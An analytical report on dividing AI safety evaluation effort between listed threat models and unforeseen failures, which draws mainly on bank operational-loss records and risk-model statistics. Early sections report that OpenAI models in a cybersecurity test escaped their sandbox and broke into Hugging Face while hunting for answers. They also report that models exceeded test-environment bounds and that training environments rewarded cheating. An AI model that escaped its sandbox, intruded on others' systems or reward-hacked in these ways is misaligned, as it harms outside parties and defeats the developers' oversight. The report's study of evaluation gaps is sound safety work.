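# Allocating AI safety evaluation effort when the worst failures fall outside enumerated threat models

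## The allocation question and the terms it uses

AI safety evaluation assesses whether an AI model can cause or enable serious harm. Developers do much of it against a threat list, a written set of dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, that a developer, regulator or bank has decided in advance to test for or model. A danger not on the list gets no test of its own. It is hard to decide how much effort a developer should reserve for unlisted dangers, because time spent looking for them is unavailable for testing the listed ones.

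Safety evaluators have few hours to allocate. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months on four questions, all about whether models subvert attempts to align or control them. Until recently, outside testers often had less time because they received the final version of a model shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Developers ration their own effort too. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards), Anthropic explains that it may skip uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, when a model does not push the frontier, because the trials are unlikely to change its assessment. Skipping these trials is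 sensible if the list of threat models is right.

### Four ways to spend the effort

Listed testing checks a model for a danger on the threat list, usually with a fixed test and a threshold. Anthropic, for instance, gives its models two long virology tasks that require designing the whole process of acquiring a pathogen, and it treats any score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on the other. Anthropic took these and other results as evidence that the model may be able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It applies protections, including classifiers that screen requests in real time, to every model it places at that level.

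Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. It is open-ended when nobody tells the testers, human or AI, which failure to look for. Purely open-ended examples are rare. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, one AI model investigates another over about 4,100 sessions, and the investigator can play the user, invent tools, rewind the conversation and try again. Some sessions aim to draw out behaviour that is surprising rather than harmful. But the audit is only partly open-ended, because people wrote most of the roughly 2,100 starting scenarios and a judge model scores the results on several dozen preset dimensions. The work of the outside laboratories in OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* is also only partly open-ended. The company calls it open-ended because the laboratories bring their own methods, but each assessment concerns a particular capability.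 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies a stricter standard, under which red teamers must be free to discover new kinds of risk and adversarial testing within preset categories does not count.

Scenario generation means writing detailed accounts of harmful events that have not happened, often followed by estimates of their likelihood and cost. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, borrow the idea from American terrorism insurance. A federal programme asked insurers to cost a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the southwest. No such attack had ever taken place, but the insurers had to estimate the property damage, the interruption to business and the claims from injured workers. Carpenter and colleagues want a standing version of this for AI,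 in which one group writes the catastrophes and an independent group prices them. They reason that somebody must imagine an event before anybody can attach a probability to it, though this also means the method leaves out any event that nobody imagines.

Resilience is the ability to limit, absorb and recover from harm whatever its cause. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected and responded to an intruder in its production systems. The intruder was an AI agent hunting for the answers to a cybersecurity test. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's description of the intrusion as "different from anything we had handled before". Its staff could detect the intrusion without having foreseen one of this kind, though they did so only after the break-in, as is usual with this kind of protection.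 Hugging Face paid for the defence, although the escaped model was OpenAI's. A developer dividing its own budget may therefore undervalue resilience, since much of it protects other people or is paid for by them.

### The uses and limits of a threat list

A list of threat models lets evaluators set a threshold before they see the results. Anthropic distinguishes models that could significantly help people with basic training produce known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) from models that could replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones (CB-2). It judged that Mythos 5.1 may have reached CB-1 but had not reached CB-2. People can argue with a judgement in this form. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* does so from outside the company, checking the CB-2 decision against the published threshold and noting how heavily it depends on evaluations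 that need a lot of human labour.

Fixed tests also let people compare one model with the next. On a set of virology questions with images, Anthropic reported scores of 0.58 for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59 for the earlier Mythos 5, and concluded that little had changed. Comparing companies is harder, but it also starts from system cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google, to judge how open and checkable the reporting was.

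Regulators need a standard to hold companies to, and a list of risks provides one. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, signatories identify a model's systemic risks, analyse each one, decide by preset criteria whether it is acceptable, and add safeguards if it is not. They do this at least once before putting the model on the market, and report to the EU's AI Office. An instruction to "look for anything bad" would be very hard to audit in this way, because a company could comply by looking briefly and finding nothing.

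The limits follow from the same design. A good result on a listed test is evidence about the route the test covers, but it doesn't show how many other routes there are. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) sorted 210 published safety benchmarks by the kind of risk they examine. In 170 of them, or 81%, the designers had defined both the risk and the triggers in advance. Another 33 looked for new instances of risks that researchers already partly understood, five covered weaknesses known from other research that safety testers had mostly ignored, and two looked for behaviour that nobody had foreseen. These counts do not measure money or staff time, and a developer's private testing may have a different balance, but they give a fair picture of what is easy to build and publish.

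Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught the recent incidents in which its models went beyond the bounds of a test environment. It lists seven possible blind spots in its behavioural audit, including very long tasks, several models working together, and conversations in languages other than English. This list is also incomplete. According to a review by an earlier model, a draft of the assessment left out some gaps that Anthropic's staff had already identified, such as thin coverage of rare but serious behaviours. The company replied that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise.

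### Operational risk, frequency and severity

Banks have long dealt with rare and serious events under the name of operational risk. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international rules on how much capital banks must hold against losses, defines it in *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* (RWA stands for risk-weighted assets) as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. The definition includes legal risk, so fines and settlements count. It excludes strategic risk, such as a bad acquisition, and damage to reputation. Operational resilience is a separate idea in the rules. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee, says that managing operational risk and managing resilience have different goals but work together to reduce how often things go wrong and how much damage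 they do.

The committee sorts operational losses into seven event types:

- internal fraud, such as embezzlement or trades that a dealer hides from the bank;
- external fraud, which includes robbery, forgery and hacking;
- employment practices and workplace safety, from discrimination claims to injuries;
- clients, products and business practices, a broad type that covers mis-selling, market manipulation, money laundering and defective products;
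- damage to physical assets, through natural disasters, terrorism or vandalism;
- business disruption and system failures, meaning hardware, software, telecommunications and utilities;
- execution, delivery and process management, which is mostly error: wrong data, missed deadlines, lost documents, disputes with suppliers.

Within any of these types, risk has two parts. Frequency is how often a loss occurs, and severity is how large it is when it does. Insurers combine them in a simple model, which Carpenter and colleagues carry over to AI:

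X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of events up to time t, each Z is the size of one loss, and X(t) is the total loss. If the size of losses does not depend on their number, the average total is the average number of events multiplied by the average size. Very different risks can have the same average total. A bank that suffers 10,000 card frauds a year at €100 each loses €1 million a year, and a once-in-a-century fire that costs €100 million averages the same amount. The bank can estimate its card-fraud risk from last year's accounts, but it could keep perfect records for decades without learning anything about its fire risk.

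AI benchmarks mostly measure something closer to frequency. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of their 210 benchmarks rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of failures, and that only 36 distinguish between levels of harm. The measured frequency often doesn't match real use, because it depends on which prompts the testers chose. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. When Yu and colleagues weighted the failures by how often real users raise each subject, they estimated about one failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and seven for hate, a larger relative difference than in the tests.

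Severity matters most where losses have a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large events make up much of the total. An invented bank has ten losses, in millions of euros: 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 12, 70 and 400. The largest loss is 80% of the 500 total, and the eight smallest together are 6%. The average loss is 50, although eight of the ten are 12 or less and the median is 3.5. Before the largest loss, the bank's analysts would have had nine losses totaling 100, with an average of about 11, and no basis in those numbers for expecting a loss of 400.

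### Four degrees of surprise

When people call a loss "unmodelled", or a failure "unforeseen", they may mean any of four things.

The most complete surprise is a harm that fits no category on the list. The bank rules exclude reputational risk, so when customers leave after a scandal, the lost business fits no event type. In AI, Yu and colleagues mention herding, in which several interacting models drift into the same behaviour, as a risk that researchers found through exploratory testing rather than predefined benchmarks.

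The next kind of harm falls in a listed category but arises through a mechanism nobody foresaw. If a bank sells an investment product as more sustainable than it is and customers sue, the Basel Committee classifies the loss under "clients, products and business practices", a category in use well before such products were common. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an AI example. Cyberattack was clearly a listed category, since the models were taking a cybersecurity evaluation when they got around their isolation from the internet and compromised another company's systems.

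People may also foresee a failure's mechanism but underestimate its size or frequency. Banks know that computers fail, but ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026) shows that the severity of technology and infrastructure failures nearly tripled, so a bank that based its estimate on earlier years would have set it too low. Anthropic checks its training environments for reward hacking, in which a model earns its score by cheating. It had used older and weaker models for these checks, and later found that about half of its computer-use environments rewarded cheating or left an opening for it.

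The last kind of danger is one that people foresaw but did not test for or act on. Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in 1995 because of one trader's hidden losses, months after its internal auditors had warned that he controlled both the dealing and the settlement of his trades. OpenAI also had warnings before the July intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

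So the Hugging Face incident appears twice. The route was a surprise relative to what evaluators had in mind when they designed the test, but less of one given the warning signs the company saw weeks before the breach. Climate change raises a similar difficulty for banks. It has no event type of its own, and the Basel Committee tells banks to classify the losses under existing types according to what happened, with storm damage under physical assets and lawsuits elsewhere. Climate change is therefore a missing category if the list should name causes, but not if it should name effects.

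These choices can determine the answer. Suppose the invented bank's six smallest losses, from 1 to 4 million, were about what its models had predicted, and the other four were each surprising to a different degree.

| How the bank had treated the danger | Loss (€ million) | Share of all losses if "unmodelled" includes this row and those above |
|---|---|---|
| No category on the list | 12 | 2.4% |
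| Category listed, mechanism unforeseen | 70 | 16.4% |
| Mechanism foreseen, size or frequency underestimated | 400 | 96.4% |
| Danger foreseen, not tested or acted on | 5 | 97.4% |

From the same ten losses, one analyst could report that the bank's list missed 2% of the damage and another that its models missed 97%, and both would have done the arithmetic correctly. Counting events instead of euros narrows the range to between one in ten and four in ten. The heavy tail makes the problem worse because the result can depend heavily on how a single event is labelled. If the €400 million loss had been the one without a category, and the €12 million loss had only been underestimated, the strictest definition would have given 80% instead of 2%.

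The best use of evaluation effort also depends on the degree of surprise. More categories would not have helped Barings, and better follow-up of warnings does not help when a harm has produced no warnings. When a developer has underestimated the severity of a harm, it needs harder versions of the tests it already runs. Only the two most complete degrees of surprise directly justify open-ended red teaming and scenario generation, while resilience has some value against all four.

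### Why banks are an informative case

Banks had a fixed list of seven event types, set out in the rules. Supervisors may ask a bank to map its past losses onto these types and document how it did so. Later readers can therefore see which categories were available when a loss occurred, without relying on memories of what people expected.

Many banks also made numerical estimates of their operational risk. Basel II, the 2004 version of the international banking rules (reproduced in Better Regulation's *V. Operational Risk*), offered three methods of setting capital against that risk. The most sophisticated, the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA), let a bank use its own statistical model. Not every bank had to use the AMA, but those that did had to produce estimates that later losses could contradict. The Basel Committee has since removed internal models from this calculation. The current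 formula starts from a measure of the bank's income and activity and, for larger banks, generally adjusts the result by average losses over the previous ten years.

In 2002 a group of financial firms set up ORX, a not-for-profit association, to share data on their operational losses. *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* (2020), a BIS working paper, draws on more than 700,000 loss events at 74 large banks between 2002 and 2017, and the database behind ORX's 2026 report holds almost 1.3 million. Because the losses are measured in money, a researcher can add up losses from fraud, floods and fines and see which events made up most of the total.

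Banks classify losses by what happened, and no known dataset records whether anyone had modelled a loss beforehand. Researchers who want the unmodelled share of losses have to reconstruct it from the date of each loss, the categories in force at the time, and any surviving models and warnings from the bank. They also have to specify which of the four degrees they are counting.

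## Loss records: where banks' largest operational losses came from

Four collections of loss records are large enough to estimate what share of losses was unforeseen. They differ in who reported the losses, which losses they exclude and when the records end.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) covers 10.6 million losses, worth €59.6 billion, that 119 banks reported to their national supervisors. Most of the banks submitted data up to December 2007 or March 2008, so the survey stops just before the losses from the financial crisis.

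The association ORX has the largest pool of bank operational loss records. In its first five years, it gathered 63,554 loss events totaling €21.8 billion, according to *ORX report rounds up loss events for members*. The total had reached €674 billion by the time of ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data* (2026). *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* (Aldasoro and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2023) uses part of this data. Members report voluntarily, and a loss qualifies only if it is at least €20,000 and appears in the bank's accounts. Each entry gives the event type, business line, region and three dates, but not the bank's name, so nobody outside ORX can compare a loss with the model the bank was using at the time.

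The most useful figures on very large losses come from public sources. *Rethinking Operational Risk Capital Requirements* (Sands, Liao and Ma, 2016) uses 3,250 losses that ORX's news service collected from company filings and the press. Sands had run Standard Chartered, a British bank, until 2015 and still held shares in it. These ties are relevant to the paper's argument against tying a bank's capital to its past losses, but they don't affect the totals, which are ORX's.

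| Records | Losses | Total | Period | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee survey | 10.6 million at 119 banks | €59.6 billion | Mostly up to the end of 2007 | Stops before the crisis losses |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | Over 700,000 at 74 banks | Scaled to bank income | 2002 to 2017 | Voluntary, anonymous, nothing under €20,000 |
| Sands and colleagues | 3,250 | About $551 billion (derived below) | Disclosed 2008 to 2016 | Only losses that became public |
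| ORX, 2026 summary | 1,292,110 | €674 billion | Recent trends cover 2020 to 2025 | Few details published |

Three of the four collections come from ORX in some form, so many of the same events must appear in more than one of them. Agreement between the collections is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks.

### A few very large losses

All the records have a heavy tail. In the Basel survey, the 1.6% of losses that reached €20,000 made up 90% of the total amount lost. The 20 largest, out of 10.6 million, came to €17.6 billion, or 29.5% of the total. Later losses among ORX's members were similarly concentrated. The ten largest each year made up between 20% and 40% of that year's total, according to Financial IT's *Operational Risk Gross Losses Reported by Global Banks Continue to Fall* (2022). In 2021, the ten largest accounted for €5.9 billion of the €20.3 billion lost across 85,585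 reported events.

The 250 largest losses in Sands and colleagues' data totaled $468 billion. They were under 8% of the events but made up 85% of all losses by value. Of the $468 billion, 76% was regulatory, meaning fines, settlements and compensation that followed official action. Fraud made up 16%, other legal settlements 4% and rogue trading 3%. Cyber losses were only 1%, although information security has led the industry's annual poll of operational risks for five years running, according to *Top 10 operational risks for 2026*.

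The regulatory losses consisted of 151 fines and settlements worth $347 billion, an average of $2.3 billion each. Three products accounted for about two-thirds of the money:

- Mortgage-backed securities, 30%. These are bonds that pay out from a pool of home loans. Banks paid for having sold them on misleading terms before the financial crisis.
- Auction-rate securities, 18%. These are long-term bonds whose interest rate is reset at frequent auctions. Banks had sold them as almost as good as cash, until the auctions failed in 2008 and investors could not get out.
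- Payment protection insurance, 18%. British banks sold this alongside loans, often to customers who had no use for it.

Wrongful foreclosure on American homes added 9%, and the rigging of benchmark interest rates added 5%. Sanctions breaches, tax cases and a few smaller groups made up the rest.

Most of these losses hit many banks at once. When regulators penalise one bank over a product, they usually go on to penalise most of the others that sold it. Sands and colleagues therefore think that taking part in a market where another bank has already paid is a better warning sign than a bank's own loss history. Because the losses cluster in this way, the 66% comes from three episodes, which are at most three independent events, however many settlements the data contain. One episode more or fewer would change the figure a good deal.

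The confidential Basel data, from before the crisis, show a milder version of the same pattern. Among losses of €20,000 or more, "clients, products and business practices" accounted for 18% of the events each year and 52% of the money lost. A few banks with huge losses drove that result. At the median bank, errors in execution and processing accounted for a larger share of the money lost. A typical bank that based its threat list on its own loss records would probably have given most attention to clerical mistakes, while the industry as a whole was losing more through the way it treated customers.

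### Payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) was meant to cover a borrower's repayments after illness, an accident or job loss. British lenders sold tens of millions of policies with loans, mortgages and credit cards. Some buyers could never have claimed for unemployment because they were self-employed. Others did not know they had bought insurance.

There were early public warnings about PPI. In September 2005 Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with debts and legal problems, made a formal complaint about it to the Office of Fair Trading. The Financial Services Authority, which regulated insurance sales at the time, reviewed selling practices the same year, found them poor, and began to fine firms in 2006. One of the largest fines, against Alliance & Leicester in 2008, was £7 million, which was tiny compared with the losses that followed. In January 2009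 the Competition Commission decided to stop lenders from selling the insurance at the same time as the loan.

Even so, the banks didn't make big provisions (money set aside in their accounts for an expected cost) until 2011. The regulator had published rules in 2010 on how firms must deal with complaints about past sales. The banks' trade association challenged the rules in court and lost in April 2011. In May, Lloyds, the largest seller, set aside £3.2 billion. Its running total rose to about £6.8 billion by the end of 2012, £12 billion by the end of 2014 and almost £22 billion by the end of 2019, nearly seven times the first figure.

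The cost Lloyds was estimating depended on other people's decisions. It rose with the number of customers who complained, and claims companies advertised heavily for business. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled for a borrower whose lender had not told her that most of her premium was commission, which opened a new route to compensation. A deadline of August 2019 then brought a final rush of claims. Firms across the industry repaid more than £38 billion.

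PPI fits several of the four degrees of surprise, depending on the date at which it is judged. Basel II had a place for mis-selling from 2004, so the category was not missing. For policies sold in the 1990s, a bank could perhaps say that it had not foreseen how the product would go wrong. By 2007 a national charity and the regulator had both described the problem, so banks that mis-sold policies that year failed to act on a known danger. In 2011, when the liability had been established, banks still underestimated its size. This history does not show what each bank's risk modellers had in their own files, but it makes PPI a poor example of an unforeseeable loss.

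In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed a capital formula that drew on ten years of losses. Deutsche Bank analysts, cited by Sands and colleagues, expected the proposal to lower Lloyds's main capital ratio by 3.9 percentage points, with 2.1 of those points due to PPI. By then Lloyds had stopped selling the product and had changed its sales process, so the loss would have weighed most heavily in the formula after the risk from PPI sales had fallen.

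### How long losses stay hidden

PPI losses took a long time to appear in banks' accounts, which is normal for losses of this type. For each event in the ORX data, Aldasoro and colleagues measured the time from the day it occurred to the day staff became aware of it, and the time from then until the bank recorded the loss in its books.

| Event type | Average days from occurrence to discovery | Average days from discovery to recognition | Total |
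|---|---|---|---|
| Business practices | 566 | 261 | 827 |
| Employee-related | 165 | 448 | 613 |
| Internal fraud | 299 | 149 | 448 |
| Transactions and process management | 254 | 143 | 397 |
| External fraud | 117 | 81 | 199 |
| Disasters | 60 | 132 | 192 |
| Technology and infrastructure | 77 | 63 | 139 |
| All events | 251 | 184 | 435 |

(Two of the totals differ by a day from the sum of their parts because of rounding.)

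A computer system failure is obvious right away, but a sales practice that harms customers can look like good business until somebody complains, and a person committing fraud inside the bank tries to hide it. The costliest type of loss for banks was therefore also the slowest to surface, taking well over two years from start to finish.

Even these averages are probably too short, because the data leave out losses that nobody has discovered yet. For this reason, Aldasoro and colleagues cut off their data at the end of 2017, although they had records into early 2019. Delays were longer in the public cases that Sands and colleagues used, where the median time to publication or settlement was six years from the start of an event and three years from its end. The two sets of figures are compatible, because the public cases are bigger than the typical ORX entry and many of them went through the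 courts.

Delays in booking losses complicate any test of whether a bank foresaw them. If a bank booked a loss in 2011 for something it sold in 2005, the fair comparison is with its 2005 threat list. Using the 2011 list would credit the bank with knowledge it gained from the loss itself. A bank that adds dangers to its list only after they appear in its accounts will also be a couple of years behind on business practices, and it may keep selling the product responsible during that time.

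Discovery also tends to come in waves. Losses in the ORX data peaked in 2009 by date of discovery and in 2011 by date of recognition. Aldasoro and colleagues trace the wave to the boom before the crisis, when, on their account, banks did the things that led to the losses. Across regions, when credit was one standard deviation further above its long-run trend, operational losses relative to income were about 8% higher after one year and 9% higher after two. Stronger supervision was correlated with faster discovery, but regions with strict supervisors also differ in other ways.

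### Estimating the unforeseen share

With the figures from Sands and colleagues the arithmetic is short. The top 250 losses came to $468 billion and were 85% of the total, so the total was

468 ÷ 0.85 ≈ $551 billion.

Mortgage-backed securities, auction-rate securities and PPI made up 66% of the $347 billion in regulatory losses:

0.66 × 347 ≈ $229 billion, and 229 ÷ 551 ≈ 42%.

Three product episodes account for about 42% of all the money lost in these public records. Calling this the unforeseen share assumes that banks had not foreseen how any of the three would hurt them, and that they had foreseen the mechanism behind every other loss. Both assumptions are doubtful. The table shows the results under other assumptions, and each row includes the losses in the rows above it.

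| What "unmodelled" means | Losses counted | $ billion | Share of all losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No category on the list | None | 0 | 0% |
| Mechanism unforeseen, but PPI treated as foreseen | Mortgage-backed and auction-rate securities | 167 | 30% |
| Mechanism unforeseen in all three episodes | The above and PPI | 229 | 42% |
| Size or frequency underestimated in every large regulatory case | All 151 large fines and settlements | 347 | 63% |
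| Size or frequency underestimated in every very large loss | The top 250 | 468 | 85% |

The zero in the top row is guaranteed because a bank must file every operational loss under one of the seven event types, and harms outside the definition are never recorded. It is therefore not evidence that the people who wrote the list had good foresight.

The pandemic is a more recent example of the same effect. ORX had no event type for it, so the ordinary statistics spread its losses across the existing types, as with climate change. ORX therefore began to tag coronavirus losses separately in 2020. By the end of 2021 its members had reported 568 of them, worth €3.4 billion, according to Financial IT. That was less than 9% of total losses for the two years, which were €20.3 billion in 2021 and higher in 2020.

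At the other end, the 85% figure is right only if no bank's models had a realistic estimate for any of the 250 largest losses. That is too strong to accept without looking at the models. The last of the four degrees, a danger foreseen but not acted on, adds almost nothing to a running total because the total already includes those losses. Counted alone, it would include PPI and probably rogue trading, since every bank had heard of Barings. Together these come to about $77 billion, or 14% of all losses.

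A loss can be hard to predict even when banks have modelled it. Sands and colleagues argue that the largest types of loss are hard to predict from past losses, though other researchers dispute this. Few banks suffer the same large penalty twice, a penalty often ends the practice that caused it, and regulators greatly increased penalties after 2008. All of this can be true of a danger that every bank has listed. In the Basel survey, the typical bank devoted 20% of its written loss scenarios to business practices. Its staff had imagined being penalised over a product, even if they could not have predicted which product, when, or for how much.

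The 42% is best read as near an upper limit on the share of losses whose mechanism was unforeseen. One reason is the warnings about PPI. Another is that mortgage-backed securities had a partial precedent. In 2002 North American banks reported very large losses connected with accounting fraud at several corporate clients, which they filed under business practices in their corporate finance divisions. The danger was therefore already in the records if "mechanism" means liability for misleading securities that a bank helped to sell, but not if it means careless descriptions of thousands of individual home loans. There is no agreed level of detail for describing a mechanism, so whether a loss counts as unforeseen can depend on the level chosen.

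Banks already had the right category for these losses, but they misjudged what could happen within it, how many banks would be affected at once and how much it would cost. A longer list of categories would therefore not have identified any of these losses.

### How well the figures hold up

The auction-rate figure, 18% of $347 billion or $62 billion, is the weakest number in the estimate. Sands and colleagues do not state whether it includes buybacks, but it very likely does. In the 2008 settlements, banks agreed to buy the frozen securities back from customers at face value, and the fines were small by comparison. UBS agreed to buy back close to $20 billion and paid a fine of $150 million. Counting the full buyback price overstates the loss, because a bank that pays $100 for a bond worth $90 has lost only $10. If the whole category is removed, the total falls to $488 billion and the other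 two products make up 34% of it. If PPI also counts as foreseen, the unforeseen share drops to 21%. A fair range for the mechanism-unforeseen share on these data is therefore 21% to 42%, leaving aside any doubts about the mortgage cases.

The paper describes the $347 billion as 76% of the top 250 losses, but it is 74% of the $468 billion total. If the 76% is correct, the amount would be about $356 billion, which would raise the headline estimate from 42% to 43%.

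Public reporting probably inflates the regulatory share. Regulators announce their fines, while a bank has no reason to publicize a payment sent to the wrong account. The 52% for business practices in the confidential Basel survey is well below 76%, but the categories and years also differ, so publicity cannot explain the whole gap. A single event can also shift public data sharply. *Op risk data* (ORX News, 2026) reported a steep rise in losses after a hack of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange rather than a bank. Including or excluding one such firm could change the total more than thousands of smaller losses at banks.

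The choice of years matters at least as much. Sands and colleagues' data cover 2008 to 2016, when banks were paying penalties for the financial crisis. The pattern was quite different in an earlier Basel Committee survey of losses in 2001. Damage to physical assets made up 29% of the money lost that year, largely because of the terrorist attacks in the United States, but only 1% in the 2008 survey. Corporate finance's share rose from 2% to 28% between the two surveys. Someone who had divided a budget according to the 2001 losses would have spent heavily on protecting physical assets and very little on corporate finance, which was about to become the most costly business line.

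Fines are an awkward measure of loss. The amount depends on the regulator's decision as well as the bank's conduct. The same PPI sales that drew fines of a few million pounds in 2008 cost billions after 2011. Some of that money was compensation, which returned income the bank had earlier booked as profit, so the net cost over the years was smaller than the recorded loss.

A more serious problem, in the opposite direction, is that the records include the bank's own losses but omit most of the losses to everyone else. Sands and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack that enters through a bank with a small share of a market and spreads until it cripples the whole market. The bank's own loss might be a tiny fraction of the damage. A ranking by recorded loss could therefore be badly wrong for dangers that fall mainly on outsiders, and the share of harm that banks failed to foresee could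 be higher or lower than the share of their own losses that they failed to foresee.

### Losses since the crisis

Annual losses among ORX's members have fallen since 2016, from about €30 billion that year to €20.3 billion in 2021. ORX reported €13.8 billion for 2024, compared with an average of €23.8 billion over the previous five years, and said the 2025 total was the lowest in five years. Conduct cases, the core of the crisis-era losses, came to €4.4 billion in 2021, or 22% of that year's total. The calculation that produced 42% would give a much smaller percentage if it used only these later years.

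ORX attributes the fall in losses to greater awareness, better risk management and digital processes, and points to fewer losses from business practices and transactions. That may be right, but the crisis penalties were also bound to run out, and banks have not yet discovered all the losses from events in the last few years. In 2022, ORX put losses from external fraud in 2020 at €5.5 billion, but its report on 2024 put them at €6.8 billion. Late discoveries, new members or changes in method could each explain some of the difference.

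The severity of technology failures nearly tripled in 2025, against the trend. ORX's summary doesn't include a total in euros for them, so their share of the year's losses is unknown. They surface faster than any other type of loss, after 139 days on average, so their 2025 figure is more complete than the one for business practices. In the Basel survey, which ended before the crisis, business disruption and system failures made up less than 2% of the total amount lost.

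## Model tests: how well banks' loss models anticipated later losses

Under the AMA, large banks had to estimate how much an extremely bad year would cost them. Researchers cannot compare those estimates directly with later losses, because the models were confidential and ORX's records are anonymous. Instead, they have studied how the models behave and whether past losses, the models' main input, predict later ones.

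### How an AMA model worked

Most banks that used the AMA chose a type of model called the loss distribution approach. As Hadley, Joe and Nolde (2018), in *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk*, describe it, a bank went through these steps:

1. Sort past losses into cells. The Basel rules had eight business lines and seven event types, which makes 56 cells, such as internal fraud in retail banking. Banks often merged cells that held few losses.
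2. Fit a frequency distribution to each cell, to describe how many losses occur in a year. Most banks used the Poisson distribution, which needs only one number, the average per year.
3. Fit a severity distribution to each cell, to describe how large a loss is when it occurs. The bank tried several standard curves and kept the one that fitted best. Where it had too few large losses of its own, it added losses from other banks.
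4. Simulate many years. For each cell, a computer draws a number of losses, draws a size for each, and adds them up. It then adds the cells together.
5. Sort the simulated years by total loss and read off the 99.9th percentile, the amount that losses exceed in only one year in a thousand. The bank had to hold that much capital.

In symbols, the total for one year is the frequency and severity sum from insurance, applied to each of the d cells:

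Z = Σⱼ Σᵢ Xᵢ⁽ʲ⁾, with j running from 1 to d and i from 1 to Nⱼ

Here Nⱼ is the number of losses in cell j and each X is the size of one loss. The required capital is the smallest amount z for which P(Z > z) ≤ 0.001.

A model of this kind contains the sizes and frequencies of losses but not their mechanisms, so a bank could not have used it to foresee that its mortgage bonds or its payment protection insurance would cause losses. At best, the model could have led the bank to hold enough capital for losses of that size from any source. The models can therefore be judged only on the third degree of surprise, where people foresee a mechanism but underestimate its size or frequency.

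The usual versions also assumed that losses occur independently and that their number is unrelated to their size. Ames, Schuermann and Scott (2015), in *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*, doubt both assumptions. Careless mortgage lending before the crisis was a single practice that led to a long series of expensive legal claims. In their own stress tests, American supervisors instead asked banks to model operational losses as an effect of unemployment and market conditions.

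### Estimating a once-in-a-thousand-years loss

When Ames and colleagues wrote, many banks had 10 or 15 years of data from which to estimate a once-in-a-thousand-years loss. They had to use a severity curve to extrapolate beyond that data, and small differences in the curve's tail have very large effects on the estimate.

A simple case shows how large. An invented bank suffers an average of 25 losses a year above €1 million, and the sizes follow a Pareto distribution, a standard curve for heavy tails. The chance that one of these losses exceeds an amount x is

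P(loss > x) = (x / €1 million)^(−1/ξ)

where ξ is the tail index. A higher index means a heavier tail. With a tail this heavy, an enormous annual total almost always comes from one enormous loss, so the chance of a total above x is roughly 25 times the chance that a single loss exceeds x. Setting that equal to 0.001 gives

x ≈ €1 million × 25,000^ξ

| Tail index | 99.9% figure | Average gap between losses above €2 billion |
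|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | €3.3 billion | 535 years |
| 0.9 | €9.1 billion | 186 years |
| 1.0 | €25 billion | 80 years |

The bank cannot easily tell which row applies to it. If the true index is 0.9, ten years of records will contain about 250 losses above €1 million. The standard estimate from that many losses will fall between 0.79 and 1.01 about 19 times in 20, and the corresponding capital ranges from €3 billion to €28 billion. Forty years of records would only halve the width of the range for the index. This is also a favourable case, because the losses follow the curve the bank has fitted.

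Real models had the same problem. Ames and colleagues describe one cell at an unnamed American bank. The bank fitted a lognormal curve, which has two parameters, and many pairs of values fitted the losses almost equally well. Depending on the pair, the required capital was $500 million, $1 billion or $5 billion. At the BIS, Aldasoro and colleagues applied two standard methods to the same ORX data and got 5.7% of income from one and 11.8% from the other. For a bank with an income of €30 billion, those are €1.7 billion and €3.5 billion.

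*Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2016) defends the AMA, but it includes a simulation in which a small change to one input greatly changed the results. The simulated bank was medium-sized and had 1,000 losses a year, ten of them from a heavy-tailed source. Raising that source's shape parameter from 2.5 to 2.8 increased the average annual loss by a third, from €136 million to €181 million, and roughly tripled the 99.9th percentile, from €1.8 billion to €5.5 billion.

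Choosing the curve adds to the uncertainty. Hadley and colleagues point out that a cell's contribution to the total can change dramatically if a different family of curves fits best the next year. In their simulations, two common statistical tests were too weak to rule out many unsuitable curves.

Later losses could do little to correct these estimates. Thirty banks observed for twelve years provide 360 bank-years. If every model were right, losses would exceed the 99.9% figure an average of 0.36 times in that period, so a record with no breaches would be weak evidence that the models were right. Even several breaches might reflect one unlucky event rather than bad models, because a single scandal can hit most banks in a market.

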